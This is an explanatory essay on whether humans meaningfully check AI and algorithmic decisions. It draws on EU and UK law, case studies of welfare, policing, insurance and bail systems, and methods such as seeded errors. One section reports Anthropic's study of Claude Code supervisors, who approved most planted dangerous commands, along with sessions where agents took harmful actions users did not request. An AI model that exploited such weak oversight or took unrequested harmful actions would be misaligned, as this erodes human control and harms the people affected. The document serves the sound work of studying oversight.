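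The argument also treats the reviewer and the organization as one person. If a caseworker wrongly stops someone's payments, the recipient loses an income and the office may face an appeal, but the caseworker probably loses very little. A reviewer who gets only half the benefit of a correct decision will check half as much, just as if checking took twice the effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference in stakes. The workers in the model understand the AI perfectly and have no bias towards it, but some still delegate more and check less than the institution would want.

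People can also stop checking abruptly. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker's best choice is nearly always to hand over everything or nothing, so of two workers with almost the same ability to spot errors, one may check carefully and the other not at all. A small improvement in the software could likewise make a careful worker stop checking. Across an office, the change may look gradual only because staff stop checking at different times.

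Even a reviewer with the right incentives can be wrong about α. Suppose she believes it is 0.9, but a software update has cut it to 0.5. With e = 0.9, she goes on checking 19% of cases when she should check 55%. She expects a payoff of 0.83 and gets 0.54. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows that when people overrate an AI, they can withdraw so much effort that a more capable system produces worse joint results over some range. Underrating it is less dangerous, since results still improve with the AI, only more slowly. Experience may not correct the mistake, because a reviewer who seldom checks has few chances to learn that she should check more. Qi and Wang cite work by de Véricourt and Gurkan showing that people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are.

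Rare errors that cause very large losses create a different problem, because α is an average. If a program recommends 1,000 payments, of which 999 gain 1 each and one loses 2,000, approving them all loses money even though the program is right 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who can't check the recommendations would do better to refuse every payment, but she is unlikely to learn this from experience. If one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, she has about a 60% chance of seeing no bad ones among the first 500. She may well miss a bad one when it does arrive. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to overlook rare faults.

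Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes very expensive when the AI rarely errs. A reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right, so only a very large reward makes it worth searching for the exception. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that the problem affects every payment scheme based only on accuracy. For a simple bonus per correct answer, the minimum payment grows in inverse proportion to the error rate, so it rises a hundredfold if errors fall from one in ten to one in 1,000. More elaborate schemes slow the increase but can't stop it. Yin and colleagues instead propose planting known errors among the cases and paying reviewers for catching them, so that the reward for attention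 no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

Finally, checking takes skill, and people who seldom practise may lose it. The model leaves this out because it covers a single decision and treats the effort of checking as fixed. If a year of rubber-stamping doubles that effort, the reviewer in the example goes from checking 19% of cases to 9.5%, and another doubling brings her below 5%. Each reduction is rational given the skill she has left, but together they can leave the organization with nobody able to step in when the AI fails. Bainbridge (1983) noted that a more advanced control system in an industrial plant can make the human operator's contribution more crucial.

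## Judging whether an advisory system is in fact deciding

The law may treat a system that officially only advises as the decision-maker. A busy reviewer may have good reasons to approve whatever a reliable system recommends, but the person whose loan or benefit is at stake may be entitled to more than a routine approval. European and British law both have tests for when a system counts as deciding. Lawmakers wrote these tests to protect the people affected, but an organization can also use them to find out how much its reviewers still decide.

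### A credit score that counted as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

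In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for an organization to avoid all this by having somebody else make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency what it knew about her. It told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and outlined its method. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

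The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a poor score. If a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is already a decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

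The CJEU's idea of a decision is much wider than the one in the Australian *Pintarich* case, where the majority required an official to have reached a conclusion. For the CJEU, a number can be enough if others act on it. Genicot points out the awkward consequence that the same score may be a decision when one bank follows it automatically but only information when another bank weighs it with other evidence. The agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how each lender will use the score.

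The judgment also suggests which figure an organization should look at first. The German court considered what happened to people with poor scores, and that can differ greatly from how often staff agree with the system overall. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 100 of them have poor scores. The bank refuses 98 of those, and it also refuses 300 of the 900 people with good scores because their income is too low. Its staff have agreed with the score in only 698 cases out of 1,000, which looks quite independent, yet a poor score almost always ends the application. (Even the 98 refusals can't show whether staff read the files and happened to agree.)

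Article 22 has not changed, though it may. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendments would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The member states' governments were more cautious than the Commission. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) proposed keeping the prohibition but making the contract exception easier to use. Under a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could also make it.

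The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl expects that in February, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The May draft still refers to decisions based solely on automated processing, so organizations would have to answer the same question about human involvement under the new text.

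### The British test

The UK GDPR, unlike the EU text, now defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). They also relax the old prohibition, so an organization may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

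In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer has to look at the case before the decision applies to the person. They need the authority to alter the outcome and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and they must consider the relevant data behind the decision. This has to happen in every case, because spot checks leave the unchecked cases with no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. The organization should record what the reviewer did.

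The requirement to review every case makes the legal label "solely automated" a poor measure of danger. The insurer's approvals in the earlier example carry that label because auditors see only one payment in ten, and only after approval, yet the risk is low. The benefits office is far more dangerous, even though a person signs every decision.

The ICO issued the guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May and a final version is to follow, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The definition is already law, but the draft's detailed criteria could change, so an organization should check for the final text before relying on them.

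British and EU practice may also differ on where the decision takes place. In an insurance example in the ICO's *What is ADM*, producing a risk score is only profiling, and the automated decision comes when the premium is set from that score without meaningful human involvement. In SCHUFA, the score itself was the decision. A company that buys scores for use in both places should therefore expect its supplier to have duties in the EU, while in Britain the duties may fall only on the company. The separate rules for British police, in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, use the same test of human involvement but cover only decisions with adverse effects.

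### A checklist

The table restates the tests as questions and applies them to the benefits office, where caseworkers have stopped the payments of everyone with a fraud score above 80. The first two questions establish whether the rules are likely to apply. The third comes from SCHUFA and the rest from the ICO's draft.

| Question | Answer that points to an automated decision | The benefits office |
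|---|---|---|
| Does the system evaluate people? | It scores, ranks or predicts, and does more than apply a fixed rule | It scores the risk of fraud |
| How serious is the effect? | It changes legal rights, or something like income, work, credit, housing or health care | People lose their income |
| What happens after a bad result? | Staff refuse nearly everyone who gets one | Caseworkers stop payments every time |
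| When does the reviewer act? | After the decision has taken effect | Before |
| Can the reviewer change the result? | No, or only with someone else's permission | Yes, under the office's rules |
| What does the reviewer look at? | Only the output | Only the score |
| Does the reviewer understand the system? | They have no training in its logic and weaknesses | Nobody has asked |
| How many cases get a real review? | A sample, or none | None, though all get a signature |
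| What does the record contain? | A name and a date | A signed form |

The office does well on timing and authority, the two points that a written procedure can settle, but fails on those that depend on how caseworkers spend their time.

An automatic rejection can be harsh and instant without being an automated decision in the legal sense, so the first question is also easy to get wrong in the other direction. If a shop doesn't accept a certain type of payment card, it made that decision in advance, and the till only applies it. The ICO takes the same view of a yes-or-no question about whether a job applicant may legally work in the UK.

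### Employers who believed they were only getting advice

The ICO found the same gap between procedure and practice among real employers. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it spoke to more than 30 that use automated tools to recruit staff. *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published in March 2026, reports that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Many had described their tools as decision support, but the evidence often suggested that no human was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

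The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or look at what happened to candidates. The ICO does not say how many had misjudged their tools, so its study can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is among British employers. Volunteers may be more careful than other employers, so the problem could be worse elsewhere.

The ICO's *Key findings* describe a conflict between saving time and reviewing every candidate, which was most noticeable when employers rejected people. One company in the report receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs and gives everyone who meets the basic requirements a personality assessment. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each application, the review would take more than 830 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work, and the company would lose much of the saving it bought the tool for. Recruiters can easily review the candidates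 near the top properly, but the thousands further down need human review most.

Some employers mistakenly thought they weren't making automated decisions, so they had not told candidates about the automation or set up the safeguards that the law requires. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considered a good start.

These findings also cast doubt on what organizations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites surveys in which 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making, and 84% of businesses that had adopted AI said they check its output. The ICO infers that solely automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. Its own recruitment study suggests another explanation, that businesses count a decision as human when a human has done very little.

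### Three systems that staff rarely overruled

VioGén, a Spanish police system, estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, which had no access to the system's internal data, reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases. Spanish officials gave The New York Times the same figure in 2024.

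Officers may not lower the risk level that VioGén assigns, so the system has formal authority to set a minimum of protection. They may raise the level but seldom do, so they also depend on its low ratings in practice. The danger lies in low ratings that officers leave unchanged. The New York Times reported that, of 98 killings in a judicial review, 55 were of women the system had rated at negligible or low risk.

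The scores contain real information about risk, so the 55 deaths don't prove that officers should ignore the system. About 83% of women with active cases had one of those two ratings. The 17% with higher ratings accounted for 43 of the 98 deaths, which means they were roughly four times as likely to be killed. An officer who follows the score will usually do no harm, but most of the women who died had one of the two lower ratings, and only an officer's own judgement could have brought them more protection. In 2025, the Interior Ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, without the lowest rating.

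Poland's job centres used a similar arrangement from 2014. Software sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 pieces of information, and the profile determined what kinds of help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in 0.58% of cases. The reported reasons for leaving it unchanged were a lack of time, fear that supervisors would question a change, and a belief that the computer was objective.

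Those clerks had the legal right to disagree with the profile, but on the SCHUFA reasoning it would almost certainly be the decision. No court had to decide whether clerks who changed six profiles in a thousand were still making decisions, because the system ended for a different reason. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have set out what data the government could collect for the profiles, and Parliament abolished the profiling in 2019.

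That question is more central to a US lawsuit over nH Predict. The software, from a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, predicts how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Under the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, a physician or other suitable health professional must review a refusal on medical grounds. Since 2024, the rules have also explicitly required insurers to consider the individual patient's circumstances. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care and doesn't decide what the insurance covers.

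The news organization STAT reported in 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length predicted by the software, nH Predict. If that applied to a single patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, staff could depart from the prediction by only about four hours. STAT also reported that employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. No court has confirmed these findings. No figure has been published for how often staff departed from the prediction, so nH Predict can't be ranked against the Spanish and Polish systems.

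Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used the software in place of doctors. They also allege that the software has an error rate of 90%, because patients win about nine in ten appeals. By their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which would be two appeals per 1,000 refusals, and the people who appeal may well have the strongest cases. The appeal results show that some refusals were wrong, but they give almost no information about the 998 that were not appealed.

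In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. The insurer had told patients in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether they had. If the case reaches judgment on that point, the court will have to examine what the physicians did with each prediction, much as the British test requires.

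### Judges who often disagreed

Kentucky shows that people don't always defer to a score. A 2011 law required judges there to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. For defendants at low or moderate risk, the default was release without payment, and a judge who chose a different outcome had to give a reason.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges would have released 90% of defendants immediately without requiring money if they had always followed the recommendation. They released 29% this way, so they departed from at least two-thirds of the recommendations to release someone. The law changed their decisions at first, but they gradually returned to their old habits.

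This independence did not necessarily make the decisions better. The economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The human involvement was still real, and it would count in the judges' favour on a test like the British one, which establishes who made the decision but not whether it was fair.

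In 2017, Kentucky's Supreme Court extended a program that takes some of these decisions away from judges. Court staff release many people accused of minor, non-violent offences on the basis of their scores, before a judge sees the case. For those defendants, a written rule now gives the score formal authority.

### Why the judges overruled the score and the clerks didn't

| System | Departures from the output | What disagreement costs the reviewer |
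|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | About 5%, all upwards | More police work for colleagues |
| Job-centre profiles, Poland | 0.58% | Time, and questions from a supervisor |
| nH Predict, US | No published figure | Discipline or dismissal, according to STAT |
| Bail scores, Kentucky | At least two-thirds of recommended releases | A stated reason, which could be brief |

Caseload can't be the whole explanation, though the Polish clerks mentioned it, because Kentucky's judges were also in a hurry and commonly made the first decision by telephone in a few minutes. People who lack time fall back on whatever is easiest, and for an experienced judge that may be a long-standing habit of demanding money.

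The duty to justify disagreement doesn't separate the cases neatly either, because Kentucky's judges had to give reasons for departing from the recommendation and still departed from it. The difference probably lies in who received the reasons. A Polish clerk had to satisfy a supervisor who could make trouble for them, while a judge wrote a short reason for the file and had no manager who could punish too many departures.

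Blame seems to matter more, though four cases from different countries can't prove it. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone knows who made the mistake, whereas nobody ever finds out if a detained person would have done no harm. The recommendation was usually to release, so following it exposed the judge to the worse kind of blame. Albright later found that a recommendation to release made judges more lenient, apart from any information in the score. Albright suggested that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame if things went wrong, but it was evidently not enough for most of them.

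The Polish clerk was safer leaving the profile unchanged. If it was wrong, the clerk could blame the computer, but a clerk who changed it would be responsible for the result. A Spanish officer who leaves a low rating in place can also blame the system, though the officer would still face difficult questions if someone were killed.

Anyone examining an advisory system can therefore ask its reviewers what would happen to them if they followed a wrong output, and what would happen if they wrongly overruled a correct one. At the benefits office, a caseworker who wrongly stops someone's payments faces few consequences, but one who keeps paying a person with a score of 90 will have to explain that decision if the person turns out to be a fraudster.

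## Measuring how much people still check

Asking reviewers what would happen to them if they overruled an AI system can explain why they defer to it, but it can't show how many of its mistakes they catch. The easiest figure to get is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change. An office can usually calculate it from its ordinary records, but can easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

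### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose an AI system gives a yes-or-no recommendation in each of 1,000 cases and gets 30 of them wrong. The reviewers, Team A, overrule it 40 times, an override rate of 4%. In 6 of those cases they correct a mistake, and in the other 34 they replace a right answer with a wrong one. Their catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers stop, is 6 out of 30, or 20%. They leave 24 of the AI's errors in place and add 34 of their own, so the final decisions contain 58 errors instead of 30.

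Team B reviews the same cases and also overrules the AI 40 times, but is right in 27 of them.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| AI errors caught | 6 of 30 (20%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 34 | 13 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 58 | 16 |

Team A's 40 overrides caught six AI errors, which is better than chance, since 40 cases picked at random would contain about one on average. But when there are only two possible answers, each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error, so overruling the AI reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. That threshold changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing an AI error does ten times as much harm as overriding a correct answer, Team A's 6 catches outweigh its 34 mistakes. An organization has to decide how the two harms compare before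 it can judge whether its reviewers are useful.

A very low override rate is just as hard to interpret. The Polish job-centre clerks changed about 0.6% of profiles, but perfect reviewers would do the same if the system erred in 0.6% of cases. The clerks' rate looks bad because of the reasons they reportedly gave for not changing profiles.

Bail judges show the same problem on a large scale. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

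Measuring whether those overrides did any good is difficult. A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. To estimate this, they relied on the court's roughly random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how all such defendants behave when released. The researchers extrapolated the pattern across judges to a judge who would release everyone.

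About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides by flipping a coin. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. The good and the poor judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so nobody could have told them apart by their override rates.

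Some of the poor overrides would have looked like independent judgement. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the weaker judges became stricter with everyone after a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges did not react this way.

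Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only new violent crimes, which addresses the objection that the judges had aims other than the one the algorithm served, such as preventing violence. The method's need for a lot of data is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to copy it. The judges had about 600 cases each on average, and the estimates were still generally too imprecise to grade judges individually.

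An organization can measure its catch rate on real cases if someone carefully rechecks a random sample, including cases the reviewers approved. But finding 100 errors means rechecking about 3,300 cases if the AI errs in 3% of them, and about 100,000 if it errs in 0.1%.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Yin and colleagues proposed basing reviewers' pay on such errors, but seeding errors is also a direct way to measure the catch rate without waiting for the AI to fail.

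Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this method on people supervising Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a research firm supplied 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

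The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a 95% interval of about two points either way. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Part of that drop may reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more requests, but habit is the more obvious explanation for a drop of that size.

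An automated check that screens each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had stopped about 15% of those 937 and approved the other 800. They stopped only 6, or 5%, of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding their review as a second line of defence would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in everyday use. This figure alone proves little, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. It is more worrying because, late in a session, the testers refused only about 5% of the planted dangerous commands, hardly more than the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse. The two groups differ, but reviewers who refuse dangerous requests about as often as ordinary ones are not usefully checking them.

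Users reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, so they evidently consider some of what it shows them. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and the user has a direct interest in its contents. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch flawed plans, since they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

The study has clear limits. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would probably have got through more often. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product, which now uses the automated check by default on most of its plans. In a blog post named after the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026)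 accepted that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the software still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Anthropic's records of real work are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random and an AI model graded the harm.

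Like programmers, people making medical diagnoses can miss an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another trial, wrong advice misled even physicians with training in AI. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from single or limited studies, which can't establish how large the effect is.

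### What usage records can show

Planting errors takes preparation, but many systems already record what their users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such records to see how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

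The simplest explanation is that people check less as they get used to the agent. Anthropic prefers the explanation that they supervise differently. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent work can watch and step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

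The reasons for interrupting make Anthropic's interpretation harder to accept in full. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% they stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. An increase in interruptions therefore partly reflects more ordinary collaboration.

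Interrupting also works only if someone is watching and the action lasts long enough for them to stop it. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds. The maintenance agent in the earlier example could do its worst damage while its supervisor was briefly away.

The records don't follow a fixed group of people, either. Those who reach 750 sessions in a few months are heavy users who may have been more trusting from the start. Some may have changed a default setting they never liked. The study does establish that approval of individual steps becomes less common with experience. To find out whether experienced users would stop a dangerous action, someone would have to plant one in a session that runs without approvals.

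People also supervised harder tasks less. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Customers may have checks that Anthropic can't see, so both figures could be too low.

Offices that don't use agents have similar records. A case-management system may log whether a reviewer opened the file and how long it stayed open. This evidence is much better for proving neglect than for proving care. A caseworker who closes a 40-page file after eight seconds has not read it, but one who keeps it open for half an hour may not have read it either. If the benefits office's log showed that caseworkers had signed 500 decisions without opening a single file, no further test would be needed to show that they weren't checking.

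### When the software fails by accident

Sometimes a software fault serves the same purpose as a planted error. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the comparison arose without anyone planning it.

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that gives calls to its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff see the score and decide whether the county should investigate the family. They need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the calls with the highest predicted risk. For more than a year, a fault wrongly set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Researchers later calculated the correct scores.

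*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared calls with similar displayed scores. If staff had simply followed the score, they would have investigated the same share of calls whether it was right or wrong. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest, so they had evidently noticed something the score did not reflect.

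Staff did respond to the tool. In a later version of the paper with a stronger statistical analysis, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the share of highest-risk calls investigated rose from 65% to 77% after the tool arrived, while the share of other calls investigated fell from 61% to 49%. The fault did not affect families at random, so those whose scores were too low may have differed from the others in ways that staff could see. That makes it hard to say exactly how well staff spotted errors, but it still means they used information beyond the score. Their corrections also seem to have been sound. In the 2020 analysis, more than half of the investigated families in the 11–15 group whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

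Staff may have been less independent when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the tool. They investigated calls that the tool had wrongly marked as highest-risk more often than similar unmarked calls, and those investigations led to services less often. Only 41 calls were wrongly marked, which is too few to be sure. But the result fits the evidence from the Polish job centres, where clerks feared questions from a supervisor.

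The favourable conditions in Allegheny may not last. Staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points.

Any organization can run a similar comparison after a software fault if it kept a record of what reviewers saw on their screens. The benefits office could do this for the faulty update that raised the scores of people with two employers. If caseworkers stopped those people's payments as often as they did for everyone else who scored above 80, they had not noticed anything wrong.

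*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) measures the leniency effect mentioned earlier using a different natural experiment, in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40%. This shows that the recommendations influenced judges, as a useful adviser's should, but not whether the judges would have resisted a bad recommendation.

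### People don't defer to everything a computer produces

The Allegheny result is a reason not to assume that people automatically trust software, and experiments in the Netherlands are another. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people to imagine that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a numerical score that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score was never the one with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which evidence to follow. Half of them learned that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that human consultants had.

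In two studies with a total of 1,509 participants, 11.1% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from the algorithm, and 10.5% did so when it came from consultants. About four in five followed the written evaluation instead. The difference between the two sources could easily be due to chance, but the studies were too small to rule out a gap of a few percentage points.

In a third study, 1,345 civil servants faced the same choice and followed the algorithm 4.8% to 8.6% less often than they followed the consultants. The study took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud. Among civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Much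 of the civil servants' distrust therefore probably came from the scandal and might fade as people forget it.

Checking was easier for participants in the Dutch studies than for the programmers who approved 86% of dangerous commands, which may explain why the results look so different. Each Dutch participant made one decision, with the contrary evidence in the same small table as the score. The programmers had to spot the danger themselves, often after dozens of harmless requests. Caseworkers at the benefits office are in a situation much more like the programmers', because they have to open a file to see the evidence against a high score, and they have handled such cases for three years. People seem to stop checking when it takes effort and rarely turns anything up, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict, rather than having a general tendency to obey computers.

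The Dutch studies also suggest that an average can hide unequal treatment. In the second study, participants of Dutch descent followed a low score 12.3% of the time when the teacher had a Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The civil servants showed the opposite pattern, again just after a scandal about discrimination. An organization that measures its catch rate should therefore check whether reviewers miss errors against some groups more often than against others.

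### Taking the AI away

None of the tests so far can show whether staff could still do the work without the AI. To find out, an organization has to withdraw it for a while and compare the results with those from before the AI was introduced.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards, as Sánchez recounts. That is a drop of about a fifth, but the study had no control group, so other changes in the clinics or their patients could explain some of it.

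A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
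| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. The loss might therefore be a habit that wears off once the AI is gone. If so, that would reassure a hospital that plans to stop using AI, but less so one whose system fails suddenly, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

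The studies may not conflict. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. A study needs almost 1,400 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%, and the Norwegian trial had that many only with both groups of doctors combined. The less experienced doctors were also still learning the job. By the last phase they had typically been in the study for about two years, and improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

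An outage is an unplanned withdrawal test. The organization should record how many cases staff complete during it, how many of their decisions a later check finds correct, and how long they take to clear the backlog. People may work unusually hard for a few hours, though, so a short outage can make an organization look better prepared than it is.

### A short protocol

Seeded errors should be the main measure, because they are the only practical way to learn how often people catch errors when the AI rarely fails. The other methods need fewer resources or measure different things.

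| Measure | Amount of data | How often | Result that should cause alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of what reviewers open | All cases | Monthly | Approvals without opening the file |
| Second opinion on overrides | About 100 overrides | Twice a year | Fewer than half are right (if both kinds of error are equally harmful) |
| Seeded errors | About 100 for each group of reviewers | Quarterly, and after a major software update or a jump in workload | A catch rate below the one the organization needs, or hardly above the rate at which reviewers reject sound cases |
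| Work without the AI | About 200 cases with known answers, before and after | Yearly | A clear fall in correct decisions, or a backlog that staff can't clear in time |

The override rate is still worth recording, since a sudden change is a reason to look closer. It should not be a target, because reviewers could meet it by overruling the AI at random.

Seeding more errors makes the measured catch rate more precise. With 100 errors and a catch rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. With 30 it is about 18 points, and with 400 about 5. A fall from 60% to 50% between two quarterly tests of 100 errors each could easily be chance, but a fall to 40% almost certainly isn't. Twenty reviewers who see five seeded errors each can give a good estimate for the office, but five errors are too few for a good estimate of any one reviewer's catch rate.

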